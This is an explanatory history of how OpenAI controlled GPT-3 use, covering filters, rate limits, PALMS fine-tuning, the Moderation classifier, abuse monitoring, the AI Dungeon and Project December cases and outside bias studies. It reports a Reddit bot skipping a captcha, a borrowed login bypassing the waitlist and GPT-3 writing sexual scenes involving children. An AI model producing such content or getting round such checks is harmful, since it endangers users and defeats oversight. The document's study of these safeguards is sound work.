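The filter's three labels indicated how concerning a text was, but not which rule it might break. When OpenAI ended the waitlist in November 2021, it published content guidelines that banned nine kinds of text.

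| Category | What OpenAI banned |
|---|---|
| Hate | Expressing, inciting or promoting hatred based on identity |
| Harassment | Text meant to harass, threaten or bully someone |
| Violence | Promoting or glorifying violence, or celebrating suffering or humiliation |
| Self-harm | Promoting, encouraging or depicting suicide, cutting, eating disorders and similar acts |
| Adult | Text meant to arouse sexual excitement or promote sexual services, except sex education and wellness |
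| Political | Attempts to influence the political process, and campaign material |
| Spam | Unsolicited bulk text |
| Deception | False or misleading text, such as fraud and disinformation |
| Malware | Attempts to generate ransomware, viruses and other harmful software |

The ban covered users who knowingly generated such text or let others knowingly generate it. A developer whose application produced bigotry by accident, as Thoughts had, might not have broken it.

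A classifier can often recognise hate, violence or sexual content from the words alone, but spam and deception depend much more on facts outside the text. The same email asking someone to confirm a delivery address could come from a courier or a thief, and a friendly message becomes spam when someone sends it to 100,000 strangers. OpenAI offered its general content filter for free and was testing filters for particular categories with some customers, but for spam and deception it also had to look at accounts and patterns of use.

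OpenAI banned adult content outright because its system had trouble telling uses apart. Markov and colleagues' later scheme for labelling text illustrates the difficulty. It separates sexual content involving minors, descriptions of sexual acts that would be illegal in real life, other erotic content, and non-erotic material such as medical information. The first three can use much the same vocabulary, so distinguishing them depends on ages and circumstances that a story may only hint at. A blanket ban avoided these judgements, but it excluded writers of legal erotica. OpenAI also reported in March 2022 that erotic output tended to go along with misuse.

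### Limits on length and volume

OpenAI also limited how much text customers could generate. These limits applied whatever the text meant, so they covered even phishing emails that no filter would recognise.

OpenAI capped the length of each output because it was worried about long misleading articles, like those people had written by hand in earlier influence operations. In a later pilot, the caps had little effect on violations of OpenAI's policies. They also hindered ordinary work. In July 2020 Sharif Shameem, a developer whose tweets AIhub collected, was using GPT-3 to format samples and found that the code for tables would not fit within a limit of 512 tokens, or very roughly 400 words.

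OpenAI set rate limits to curb spam and misleading content, which are most useful to abusers in large amounts. The limits also helped customers control their spending.

Token quotas limited a customer's total usage over a longer period, such as a month, and customers had to ask OpenAI to raise them. Rate limits and quotas work best together. Suppose, for illustration, that a spammer has a quota of 2 million tokens, sends 60 requests a minute and gets 200 tokens back each time. Ignoring the length of the prompts, the spammer can use the whole quota in under three hours. With a limit of six requests a minute, this takes nearly 28 hours, which gives OpenAI about a day to notice. Neither limit does much to prevent harm that needs only one text, such as a threatening letter.

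### Changing the model

Filters and limits did not change GPT-3 itself. In June 2021 OpenAI published a study of training the model to produce better text. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on just 80 question-and-answer pairs.

The researchers first chose eight categories of sensitive topics and wrote a position for the model to take on each. On human characteristics, for example, the model's answers should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. The researchers then wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and ten targeted categories in which GPT-3 had done badly, including "What makes a person beautiful?" A professional writer supplied answers of between 40 and 340 words, and the researchers edited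 some of them to fit the positions.

Fine-tuning on any well-written text might have improved GPT-3, whatever values the text expressed. To test this, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned a second set of models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. They compared these control models with the original models and the values-targeted ones, at sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

The test used five new questions for each category, and each model produced three answers to each question. Three human raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had produced it. The researchers also scored the answers with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic.

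The values-targeted models got better human ratings and lower average toxicity scores than the originals at every size, with the greatest gains in the largest model. The largest original model had the highest average toxicity, and its values-targeted version had the lowest. The control version scored between them, so training on good prose reduced toxicity, but training on the chosen values reduced it more. On most tests of general ability, the largest values-targeted model's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's.

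A separate test showed that fine-tuning could replace one bias with another. Solaiman and Dennison generated 800 outputs for each prompt about gender, religion and race and identified the most common descriptive words. For women, the original models' top words included "Mom" and a slur, while the values-targeted models produced "Independent" and "Tomboy". For Muslims, the largest original model's top word was "Brotherhood", a reference to Islamism. The largest values-targeted model produced "Heterosexual" instead, and some smaller ones still produced "Terrorism".

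PALMS was a promising answer to the kind of failure Thoughts had exposed, in which an innocent prompt led to an offensive reply. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate misuse. The raters judged answers to questions on sensitive topics, so the results do not show whether someone determined to get abusive text from the fine-tuned model could have done so. Some misuse, such as writing a fraudulent invoice, also requires no toxic language.

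Solaiman and Dennison described their method as relatively low-cost. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), a paper on the values that GPT-3 reproduces, welcomes the method's reliance on people but calls it expensive in labour, time and money. Both assessments are reasonable. Writing 80 answers costs little compared with training GPT-3, but those answers reflected an American outlook, and Solaiman and Dennison acknowledged that doing the same for the many cultures affected would be difficult.

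### Training a better filter on customers' traffic

Markov and colleagues at OpenAI built a new filtering classifier that scored text separately for eight categories. Five were broad (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), and three covered the most severe cases (sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence).

Markov and colleagues found that classifiers trained on public datasets did badly on the text that passed through OpenAI's API. The public datasets were mostly short passages from sources such as Twitter and Wikipedia, whereas API customers sent much longer texts, often with worked examples in the prompt. They therefore trained their new classifier partly on customers' traffic.

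The team first took a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored each text with the latest version of the classifier. They then selected texts for people to label, including some chosen at random, some that the classifier rated as likely to be harmful, and some with scores close to 0.5, which indicated uncertainty. They used the labelled texts to train a new version and repeated the process. This method is called active learning, in which the current model is used to help select the most useful training examples for the next one.

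To measure the benefit of active learning, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds of training. In each round they scored 500,000 texts from customers' traffic and selected about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the texts selected by active learning contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of those selected at random. For hateful threats, the share was 0.67% rather than 0.03%, or about 13 examples per 2,000 labels instead of fewer than one.

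In a second experiment, Markov and colleagues compared classifiers trained on different data. They started with about 90,000 public examples, added 69,000 synthetic ones built largely from templates, and then added 60,000 labelled texts from customers' traffic. They tested each classifier on other customer traffic, using a score that summarises the trade-off between catching harmful text and avoiding false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

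| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With customer traffic as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

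Customer traffic improved the filter in every category, most of all self-harm. This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI learned things from deployment that it could not have learned beforehand, since nobody had such traffic before the API opened. It also means customers used GPT-3 for a long time before OpenAI had the filter that their use made possible.

Markov and colleagues got part of the benefit without labelling any traffic. They trained the classifier to represent public and customer texts so similarly that a second network could not easily tell them apart, so that what it learned from one would apply to the other. With only public labels, the method raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. Once they had 60,000 labelled customer texts, the method made little difference to most categories.

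The synthetic examples addressed a fault like the one behind the "lesbian" warning. Earlier versions of the classifier had labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in either an ethnic group or an object, such as a black blanket, to teach the classifier that neither a group's name nor an insult is hateful on its own.

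Staff also red teamed each new version of the classifier before releasing it. They found that it gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. It also had trouble telling hatred of Black people from dislike of black cats. Staff used such findings to build more training examples. Deliberate misspellings could still mislead the classifier, the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score, and only about 5% of the training texts were in languages other than English.

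OpenAI withheld its test set of customer traffic for privacy and legal reasons, so outsiders could not check those results. On public data that OpenAI had labelled itself, its classifier scored higher than Perspective API for hate (0.80 to 0.69) and violence (0.74 to 0.52). Perspective did better on four of the five categories in a set of comments from Jigsaw, which makes Perspective. Each classifier had an advantage on data labelled according to its own definitions, so the fairer comparison is on two outside collections of hateful posts. OpenAI's classifier scored higher on both, but by smaller margins (0.65 to 0.60 and 0.91 to 0.88).

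OpenAI released the classifier in August 2022 as the Moderation endpoint, which developers could use for free on text from its API. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* says that it detected sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm. It did not cover spam, deception, political campaigning or malware. In 2026 the endpoint is still free and also checks images, according to OpenAI's *Moderation*. Developers can request its scores along with a model's reply, but they have to decide what to do with a flagged result.

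## Monitoring live use and cutting off access

A content filter checks one piece of text at a time. To catch spam, fraud or products that no longer matched their approved purpose, OpenAI had to monitor how customers used GPT-3 over days or weeks and then decide how to respond.

### What OpenAI could see

Each request carried the customer's API key, so OpenAI could read each customer's prompts and GPT-3's replies, count the requests, see when they arrived, and compare customers.

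OpenAI could not see where text went after GPT-3 generated it. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) describes a pseudonymous blog that Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, made with GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. Porr had no access to the model, so he asked a PhD student who did to run prompts for him. To OpenAI, this would have looked like a PhD student writing articles about productivity. Porr supplied a headline and an introduction, picked the best of several outputs and published it with very little editing. His first post reached the top of Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers, and the blog had 26,000 views in a week.

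OpenAI could see even less about who was responsible for misuse when people reached the model through a developer's application. Suppose a homework helper has 5,000 pupils, and one of them uses it to write threats to a classmate. All the pupils' requests carry the developer's key, so OpenAI can see that the application occasionally produces threats, but only the developer can match them to a login. OpenAI can warn the developer or cut off all 5,000 pupils, but it cannot ban only the pupil responsible.

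OpenAI later dealt with this problem by giving developers a way to mark which end user sent each request. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* advises developers to give each user a unique code and attach it to that user's requests. The developer makes the code by hashing a username or email address. Hashing always gives the same result for the same input but is hard to reverse, so OpenAI can see, for example, that 40 suspicious requests came from one person without learning who it is. These codes replaced an earlier "user" field with the same purpose.

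In its current safety guide, OpenAI adds that identifiers reduce the chance that one user's misuse will disrupt access for everyone else. But they work only if developers send them, and a banned user can return with a new email address.

OpenAI also needed to keep text long enough to investigate a pattern of use. A later version of OpenAI's *Data usage policies* sets a 30-day limit on keeping API data to monitor abuse, but it is less clear how long the company kept text in 2020 and 2021.

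### Searching 4.5 billion words a day

By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI. At 250 words a minute, one person can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI would have needed 37,500 people to read everything. It could have checked one word in a thousand with about 38 people, but random checks are a poor way to find rare abuse. If a customer generated 20,000 words of threats in a day, the sample would include, on average, only 20 of those words.

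OpenAI therefore needed software to select material for its staff to review, and someone had to decide what the software should detect. In March 2022, OpenAI acknowledged that it had first built its detection systems around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content. It also said that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it. Both problems are relevant to AI Dungeon, a game in which the misuse was sexual.

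### From a warning to the loss of access

OpenAI's September 2020 rules gave it broad grounds for ending access. OpenAI said it would cut off harmful uses and also applications with "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users". This made developers answerable for what their users did, even if the developers meant no harm.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a fixed procedure for using these powers. It told the developers of AI Dungeon and Project December what was wrong and asked for changes, and both understood that they could lose access if they refused. OpenAI's own staff made these decisions, and the company that wrote the rules, looked for breaches and chose the penalty was also the developers' supplier.

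OpenAI later reported that it had stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse GPT-3, but it named few of them, so the best evidence of how enforcement worked comes from cases that reached the press. These cases probably make OpenAI's monitoring look worse than it was, because a spammer OpenAI quietly banned on the first day would not have made the news.

### The Reddit bot

In late September and early October 2020, an account called thegentlemetre answered questions on AskReddit, a Reddit forum with more than 30 million users. It posted answers several paragraphs long about once a minute. The Independent's *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* quotes the Reddit user who first drew attention to the account by asking how anyone could write so many long, deep posts so quickly.

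The software engineer Philip Winston looked into the account and thought its answers resembled GPT-3's. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports that he shared his theory in a Reddit group about GPT-3. A user there called Wiskkey noticed a similarity to Philosopher AI, a text generator the developer Murat Ayfer had built on GPT-3. The biggest clues were in an answer about the fictional monster Cthulhu, which contains the label "Phil. AI:" twice. Gizmodo also notes that the answers tended to be six paragraphs long, the most Philosopher AI would produce.

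Wiskkey told Ayfer, who confirmed that the posts came from his application and said its bot detection seemed to be broken. Philosopher AI's iPhone app used a captcha, a test to distinguish people from programs. Ayfer told Gizmodo that someone had worked out how the app operated and found a way to skip the test. He fixed the fault, and the long answers stopped after just over a week. The account later posted a few one-sentence replies, apparently written by the person behind it.

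Many of the bot's answers were harmless, including a popular story about people who lived in elevator shafts. Others promoted conspiracy theories. When someone asked formerly suicidal people for advice, the bot replied that it had often felt like killing itself but that its parents, teachers and friends had kept it alive. The answer received 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies.

A content filter would have been unlikely to block this answer, which was kind and did not encourage self-harm. It was harmful because readers believed it described a real survivor's experience. OpenAI's rule that users must know when a machine has written something did not prevent this. Philosopher AI's users knew that a machine wrote its answers, but the people reading this one on Reddit were not using Philosopher AI.

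The episode tested whether Ayfer or OpenAI could spot an automated user behind an ordinary application. Ayfer's captcha failed, and none of these reports indicates that OpenAI noticed the bot. It would have been hard to find from the volume of text alone. Posting once a minute for a full day, at 200 words a post, would produce 288,000 words, less than one part in 15,000 of GPT-3's daily output the following March. A limit on each user's requests, enforced on Ayfer's server, would have been more useful because it would have slowed the bot even after its owner got past the captcha.

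Because access to GPT-3 ran through an API, Ayfer could stop the bot by changing his own system once somebody complained. Nobody could have stopped it this way if its owner had been running a downloaded model such as GPT-2. But the bot was also unusually easy to catch. The Next Web pointed out that its speed and its resemblance to Philosopher AI may have exposed it, and that later impostors might conceal themselves better. A bot that posted twice a day could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

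### AI Dungeon before the filter

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game by Latitude, a start-up in Utah. A player types what their character does, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched it in December 2019 using GPT-2, and Utah Business reports that it had more than a million players within six weeks. The game moved to GPT-3 in July 2020.

OpenAI promoted AI Dungeon as an example of what GPT-3 could do, even though players could type anything, which made the game about as open-ended as an application can be. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but made an exception for Latitude, the game's developer.

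The game had shown signs of trouble before GPT-3. Within days of its launch, Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton acknowledged on Reddit that several players had sent him stories that left them deeply uncomfortable. In the early months, players also reported that the game sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added a safe mode that blocked certain words, but some players found that this improved the erotic writing because the model used more euphemisms.

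Walton told Utah Business in February 2021 that Latitude was still looking for ways to restrain the model. He wanted to help players avoid material they disliked but did not intend to police their stories. Two months later, OpenAI's concerns about sexual stories involving children forced him to change this approach.

### Who found the stories about children

OpenAI and Latitude have given different accounts of how this happened. OpenAI gave its account to Wired in 2021, and Latitude gave its own in *OpenAI and Filters*, a 2023 AI Dungeon help page. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, described the events in a 2025 *New York Times* essay, also published in DT Next as *Moral hazard*.

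| Account | How the stories came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2021 | A new monitoring system found them in April 2021 | OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately |
| Latitude, 2023 | Latitude learned in early 2021 that players were publishing them | Latitude started talks with OpenAI, which changed its content policy |
| Adler, 2025 | Adler discovered the problem in spring 2021 | OpenAI banned erotic uses after months of debate |

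The two companies' accounts are mostly compatible. Latitude may have found stories that players had published in the game, while OpenAI's system would also have detected private ones. The accounts conflict over which company approached the other. OpenAI gave its version within weeks of the events, whereas Latitude wrote two years later, when it was trying to win back its players. Adler supports OpenAI on the discovery, but he worked there, and his account doesn't rule out an earlier warning from Latitude.

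Players had noticed the problem long before either company acted on it. OpenAI intervened about nine months after GPT-3 was added to the game. If OpenAI's account is right, its monitoring did eventually work, but it was a late substitute for a filter, which OpenAI had not required.

It is also unclear whether the stories broke a written rule at the time. Utah Business reports that they violated OpenAI's terms of service, while Latitude says that OpenAI changed its policy to ban them. OpenAI later admitted, without mentioning AI Dungeon, that it had been slow where it lacked clear policies, which fits Latitude's version.

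### The rushed filter and the privacy objection

Latitude says OpenAI gave it a choice between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's. Latitude considered OpenAI's filter too strict for an adventure game because it did not allow sex or fantasy violence. It also believed OpenAI might shut the game down, so it rushed out its own filter.

On 26 April 2021 Latitude began testing the filter without telling players. Some players got a message that the AI did not know what to say, and soon worked out that it appeared in sexual stories involving children or animals. Latitude explained the test the next day. By then players were also complaining about false alarms. In one well-known example the filter flagged "8-year-old laptop", the kind of mistake a simple filter would make if it looked for young ages without checking what they described.

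These mistakes had serious consequences because the first version of the system banned players automatically, so an innocent player could lose their account.

A person could have checked each case before banning anyone, but many players objected even more strongly to that. Latitude planned to have staff read flagged stories, including private ones. One player, Mimi, told Wired that players felt betrayed. She estimated that she had written more than a million words with the game, including poetry and erotica. Other players accepted a ban on sexual material about children but feared that Latitude would gradually extend it to other subjects.

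The privacy objection has force, because people wrote things in AI Dungeon that they never intended to show anyone, and most of those who wrote about sex were not breaking the rule against depicting children. But software could not reliably distinguish a story about a child from one that mentioned an old laptop. Without someone to read the flagged text, Latitude had to accept either more wrongful bans or more of the stories it was trying to stop. Until it knew how often the filter was wrong, it could at least have blocked the text without banning the player.

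Latitude says that OpenAI's policy required it to review stories by hand, and that it ended the practice in August 2021 because players' privacy concerns were valid. It is unclear what Latitude and OpenAI agreed to instead. Latitude later changed its main AI supplier and stopped relying on a single one. By 2023 it was encrypting players' stories, and its staff no longer moderated unpublished ones.

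Players reacted before these changes took effect. The game's rating on Google Play fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. A rival called NovelAI, which used the openly available model GPT-Neo, gained over 6,000 members on its chat server within days, before it had a working product. OpenAI could force Latitude to change its game, but it could not control what the same players did with GPT-Neo, which another group had developed.

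### The leaked stories

A security flaw in AI Dungeon let outsiders roughly estimate how common sexual stories were. A player discovered that every story in the game was publicly accessible and downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April 2021. Wired reports that he analysed 188,000 of them and found that 31%, or about 58,000, contained words suggesting they were sexually explicit.

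This figure is useful, but the analyst searched for words, so he could have counted a story with one crude joke and missed one written entirely in euphemisms. The four days may not have been typical, and it is unclear how he chose the 188,000 stories from the larger download. More importantly, the 31% covers sexual content of all kinds. Readers cannot tell from it how many stories involved children, or whether the player or the model introduced the sexual material.

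Adler wrote in 2025 that one analysis had found that more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". If he meant the same sample, his wording overstates the evidence, because a story that contains a suspicious word is not necessarily explicit.

The leak also strengthened the privacy objection. Players who worried about Latitude's staff reading their stories learned that a stranger had already been able to download them. Latitude fixed the flaw, but any system that stores private text for moderators to check creates a risk that the text will leak.

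### Sexual content from the model itself

Latitude had fine-tuned its model on stories to make it better at adventures. Players later found unsafe material in those stories, and Latitude admitted it should have screened them. It removed the material and trained a new model, but concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from unsafe text. The game therefore continued to produce such content, and Latitude says it banned some players for things they had not written.

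Adler agrees that the model sometimes started the sexual encounters, which makes it difficult to decide who is responsible for a flagged story. A language model needs the earlier text to continue a story, so a prompt in a game like this mixes the player's words with the model's earlier sentences. Suppose a player writes that a knight enters a tavern and the model adds a sexual scene with a child. If the player continues the story, that scene becomes part of the next prompt, and a filter checking the prompt could attribute the scene to the player. Latitude needed to separate the player's words from the model's before it banned anyone.

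The case showed that filtering training data, fixing the model and policing users were all ways to control the same harmful output. OpenAI and Latitude had neglected the first two, so players bore more of the burden.

### OpenAI's later plans for erotica

OpenAI banned all erotic uses of its models in November 2021, saying that harmful uses were difficult to tell from acceptable ones. Adler puts more weight on users' emotional attachment to chatbots, which he thought could be dangerous for people with mental health problems. He says the team had no objection to erotica in itself but lacked the tools to manage it safely.

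On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the mental health problems of people using ChatGPT and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler wrote in his essay that Altman had offered little evidence that the problems had been mitigated. He wanted OpenAI to publish regular figures on mental health risks so that outsiders could see whether the risks had fallen.

OpenAI dropped the plan five months later, according to a *Financial Times* report described in *OpenAI Won't Proceed With Launch of Sexy Chatbot* (Carroll, 2026). Carroll also cites an Ars Technica report that some employees had been reluctant to build the chatbot and some investors had worried about the consequences. Blaze News, citing the *Financial Times*, adds that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on its main products and expected little benefit from this one. Carroll speculates that lawsuits over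 ChatGPT's effects on users may also have mattered.

### Project December

Project December was a website where people could talk to chatbots with almost any personality. Its creator, Jason Rohrer, who had designed 19 video games, first used GPT-2. Then a Twitter follower sent him a login for GPT-3's private beta. Fagone (2021) says in *The Jessica Simulation*, an article for the *San Francisco Chronicle*, that Rohrer was not supposed to have the login. Rohrer used it to open the site to the public in the summer of 2020.

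For $5, anyone could chat with ready-made characters such as Samantha, a friendly companion, or create their own by writing a short introduction and one example of how the character spoke. One user made about 125 characters. The service was close to the kind of product OpenAI was most reluctant to approve, and it had far more users than the five at which a developer needed approval.

On 24 September 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian writer, made a chatbot of his fiancée, Jessica Pereira, who had died of liver disease in 2012. He gave it a few of her old messages and a paragraph about her, and his first conversation with it lasted ten hours. He posted part of the conversation on Reddit, so anyone could have learned that autumn how people were using the site.

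The *Chronicle* published Fagone's article on 23 July 2021, as Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* confirms. Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021) dates the article to July 2020, but Rohrer had not built Project December by then. The 2021 date means the site had been running for nearly a year when OpenAI confronted him.

The article brought Project December a lot of attention, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Within days of the article's publication, OpenAI told him it was worried that people could create racist or overtly sexual chatbots. In an interview with CodeNewbie during the dispute, Rohrer said OpenAI wanted him to record all conversations and flag some of them, or else stop using its API, but he refused.

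On 1 September Rohrer posted on Twitter that he had received Samantha's "death sentence" from OpenAI by email. Futurism reports that Samantha ran on weaker models for a time before he shut it down. On 11 September, according to NDTV (2021), he urged developers to abandon plans to use GPT-3.

Rohrer's main argument was that a conversation with a chatbot was the most private kind possible, because no other person took part, and that adults should be free to type what they liked. He also told CodeNewbie that GPT-3 could play so many characters only because it had learned from such a wide range of writing, some of it vile. He said OpenAI's rules were blocking most of the innovative uses of the technology.

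Rohrer is the main source for OpenAI's reasons, since the company did not respond to a request for comment from The Register, a technology news site. He said OpenAI feared that people would act on a chatbot's advice. In its most serious example, a depressed person asked whether to kill themselves and the chatbot said yes. OpenAI also worried about someone asking how to vote, a concern Rohrer found silly.

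Rohrer called the idea that these chatbots could be dangerous laughable, but the suicide example deserved a better answer. Project December attracted people in distress, and Barbeau lived with anxiety and depression. An adult's consent to talk to a machine does not cover being told to die. Rohrer normally could not read his users' conversations, so he would not have known if a chatbot had said this to one of them.

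Another weakness in Rohrer's privacy argument was that his users' private conversations were already passing through OpenAI's servers. GPT-3 had no memory of a conversation, so Project December had to send it much of the earlier dialogue with every new message. Rohrer complained that this was expensive, because OpenAI charged for every word he sent. He could still refuse to keep his own records of the conversations and search them for OpenAI.

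He still had good reason to be wary of keeping such records, as the AI Dungeon leak had shown. An automatic check that looked for talk of suicide and displayed a helpline, without storing the conversation, would have addressed part of OpenAI's concern while intruding less on users' privacy. It would not have resolved OpenAI's concern about racist or sexual characters.

The Next Web (2021) defended OpenAI in a commentary that dismissed Project December as silly snake oil. That criticism concerns the product's quality and does not help to decide whether it was dangerous enough to shut down. Over the following months, Barbeau became calmer and less troubled by guilt, and he gave the chatbot some of the credit. His experience shows that the shutdown removed something of value, though one case cannot show that such chatbots are safe for grieving people in general.

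Project December got past most of OpenAI's controls. Rohrer bypassed the waitlist with a borrowed login and opened the site without the review that OpenAI required. He said it had survived by "flying under OpenAI's radar". The capacity limit worked better, because Rohrer had to ask for more, and OpenAI learned from the newspaper article what he was asking it to support. Once OpenAI decided to act, it could cut off the site's access to GPT-3 within weeks.

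That power also affected users who had broken no rule. Before the shutdown, Jessica's sister Amanda had told Fagone that she doubted whether talking to a simulation was a healthy way to cope with death. She wondered whether people would have to grieve all over again if the AI became unavailable.

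## What outside researchers found when OpenAI gave them access

OpenAI confronted AI Dungeon and Project December only after people had been using them for months. It had also invited some outsiders to look for GPT-3's faults. Its Academic Access Program gave selected researchers free use of the API, and several of them tested how readily GPT-3 would produce harmful text.

### Who got access

According to *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis on how AI researchers and companies control access to their work, OpenAI's application form listed five areas of research: fairness and representation, robustness, model exploration, interdisciplinary research, and potential misuse. Applicants could also suggest others.

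In September 2020 OpenAI said it had tens of thousands of applicants for the programme and was starting with "a very limited number of researchers". It named three partners with early results: the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI described the programme as part of its research into misuse, but it gave priority to applications about fairness and representation.

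An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the programme included more than 15 universities, and that some professors had ten people working on ten projects. Shevlane dates the interview to November 2021 but also places it four months after the beta opened, so the figure probably describes late 2020. One group ran so many experiments that it became OpenAI's third-biggest customer for a couple of weeks, and the company had to explain that free access was costing it a lot of money. Other researchers had monthly quotas and had to choose which experiments to run on the largest model.

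Academics also got access informally, much as developers did. Shevlane received it after asking someone at OpenAI for an interview. Another researcher complained on Twitter about not having access, and the next day thanked OpenAI's chief technology officer for providing it.

Researchers could send GPT-3 any prompt and adjust settings such as the length and randomness of its replies. They could not examine its weights, internal activity or training data, so they had few ways to find out why it wrote what it did, or to check whether it had copied a passage from the web.

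### Extremist writing

McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, assessed how useful GPT-3 would be to violent extremists. Their centre at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write extremist manifestos in 2019, so they could compare the two models. Fine-tuning GPT-2 had taken 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer, which they chose to match the means of a group without state backing. The fine-tuned model's output always sounded like a manifesto, and a version trained on one ideology could not easily switch to another. Instead of fine-tuning, GPT-3 needed only a few examples in the prompt.

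In their most informative test, McGuffie and Newhouse asked GPT-3 questions about a conspiracy theory and got neutral, mostly accurate answers. When they added three examples of a believer's answers to the prompt and asked the same questions again, GPT-3 replied as a believer throughout. It also continued conversations from an extremist forum in several voices, wrote manifestos for different ideologies, and produced hostile comments in Russian that were understandable but less grammatical than its English.

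McGuffie and Newhouse judged the danger using four features of online radicalisation from earlier research. Radicalising material builds a strong group identity, makes a movement look large, works well among anonymous users, and repeats stories that affect how people feel and act. They concluded that GPT-3 could supply text with these features. Their published examples came from the first or second attempt at each prompt, so they were not picked from dozens of attempts.

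The researchers did not report how often GPT-3 failed, and they judged the text themselves instead of showing it to readers. They recommended a survey to find out whether people would believe it. They also noted that extremists might be suspicious of synthetic text because they distrust outsiders.

McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's safeguards strong and worried more about copies of GPT-3 that had none. But their paper describes no attempt to bypass the safeguards, and they had OpenAI's permission to generate this material. Their study is good evidence about the model, but little evidence of whether an extremist could have generated the same text despite the waitlist, application review and monitoring.

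### Offensive replies to ordinary text

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often language models produce offensive text when they continue sentences from the web. The researchers collected 100,000 English sentences from pages linked on Reddit and used the first half of each as a prompt. Each model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Google's Perspective API scored the continuations, and the researchers counted a score of at least 0.5 as toxic.

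GPT-3 was about as likely to produce toxic text as the smallest version of GPT-2, although it had more than a thousand times as many parameters and wrote much better. In 25 attempts per prompt, GPT-3 produced toxic text at least once for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones, compared with 88% and 48% for GPT-2. The two models also had similar toxicity when they wrote without a prompt. Gehman and colleagues thought this might be because OpenAI had designed GPT-3's training data to resemble GPT-2's.

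The 50% figure is the chance of getting at least one toxic reply in 25 attempts at a non-toxic prompt, not the share of GPT-3's replies that were toxic. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, the chance on each attempt would be about 2.7% (1 − 0.5^(1/25) ≈ 0.027). That is still a serious fault in a service that produced billions of words a day.

The figure also describes only unfiltered output. The team did not use OpenAI's content filter, according to *Real Toxicity Prompts*, the Allen Institute for AI's web page about the study. A developer who used the filter would probably have blocked some of this text, but the study does not show how much.

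Gehman and colleagues also tested ways to reduce toxicity, but only on GPT-2. Further training on non-toxic text cut the share of non-toxic prompts that led to a toxic continuation from 48% to 23%. Blocking a list of offensive words cut it only to 43%. A third method, which adjusts the model's internal calculations as it generates text, cut the share to 17%, but each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. They could not have tried this method on GPT-3 through the API, because it requires access to the model's internals.

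Perspective measured toxicity imperfectly. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the researchers' own judgements of human-written web pages, but only 0.65 with their judgements of text by GPT-2. It also tended to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities, as did OpenAI's own filter.

### Bias against Muslims

OpenAI had reported in its launch paper that GPT-3 associated Islam with words such as "terrorism". Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, showed how strongly that association affected ordinary sentences. They used the Playground and the API, which they said OpenAI had released to "select researchers and developers". They do not credit the Academic Access Program, so they may have got access another way.

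Abid and colleagues had GPT-3 complete the same neutral opening about two Muslims 100 times, and 66 of the completions were violent. When they wrote "Christians" instead, between 13% and 15% were violent. In a separate test, GPT-3 completed an analogy about Muslims with a word for terrorism or terrorists 23% of the time. The violent completions varied in their settings and weapons, so GPT-3 was not just repeating a few headlines.

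The researchers counted a completion as violent if it contained a word from a list that included "shot" and "bomb". This could misclassify completions. In one example from their appendix, two men order shots of vodka, which would count as violence. In another, two men rob a bank and point guns at people, but the passage contains none of the listed words. Such errors could occur with any religion, so they are unlikely to account for a gap as wide as 66% to 15%.

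Abid and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they added a short sentence praising Muslims before the prompt, the share of violent completions fell to 46% on average across 50 adjectives. With the six most effective adjectives it fell to 20%, still above the figure for Christians. But the praise also changed the topic of the completions. An adjective about luxury, for example, led GPT-3 to write about money, so a developer could not have added such a sentence to every prompt without making the product worse.

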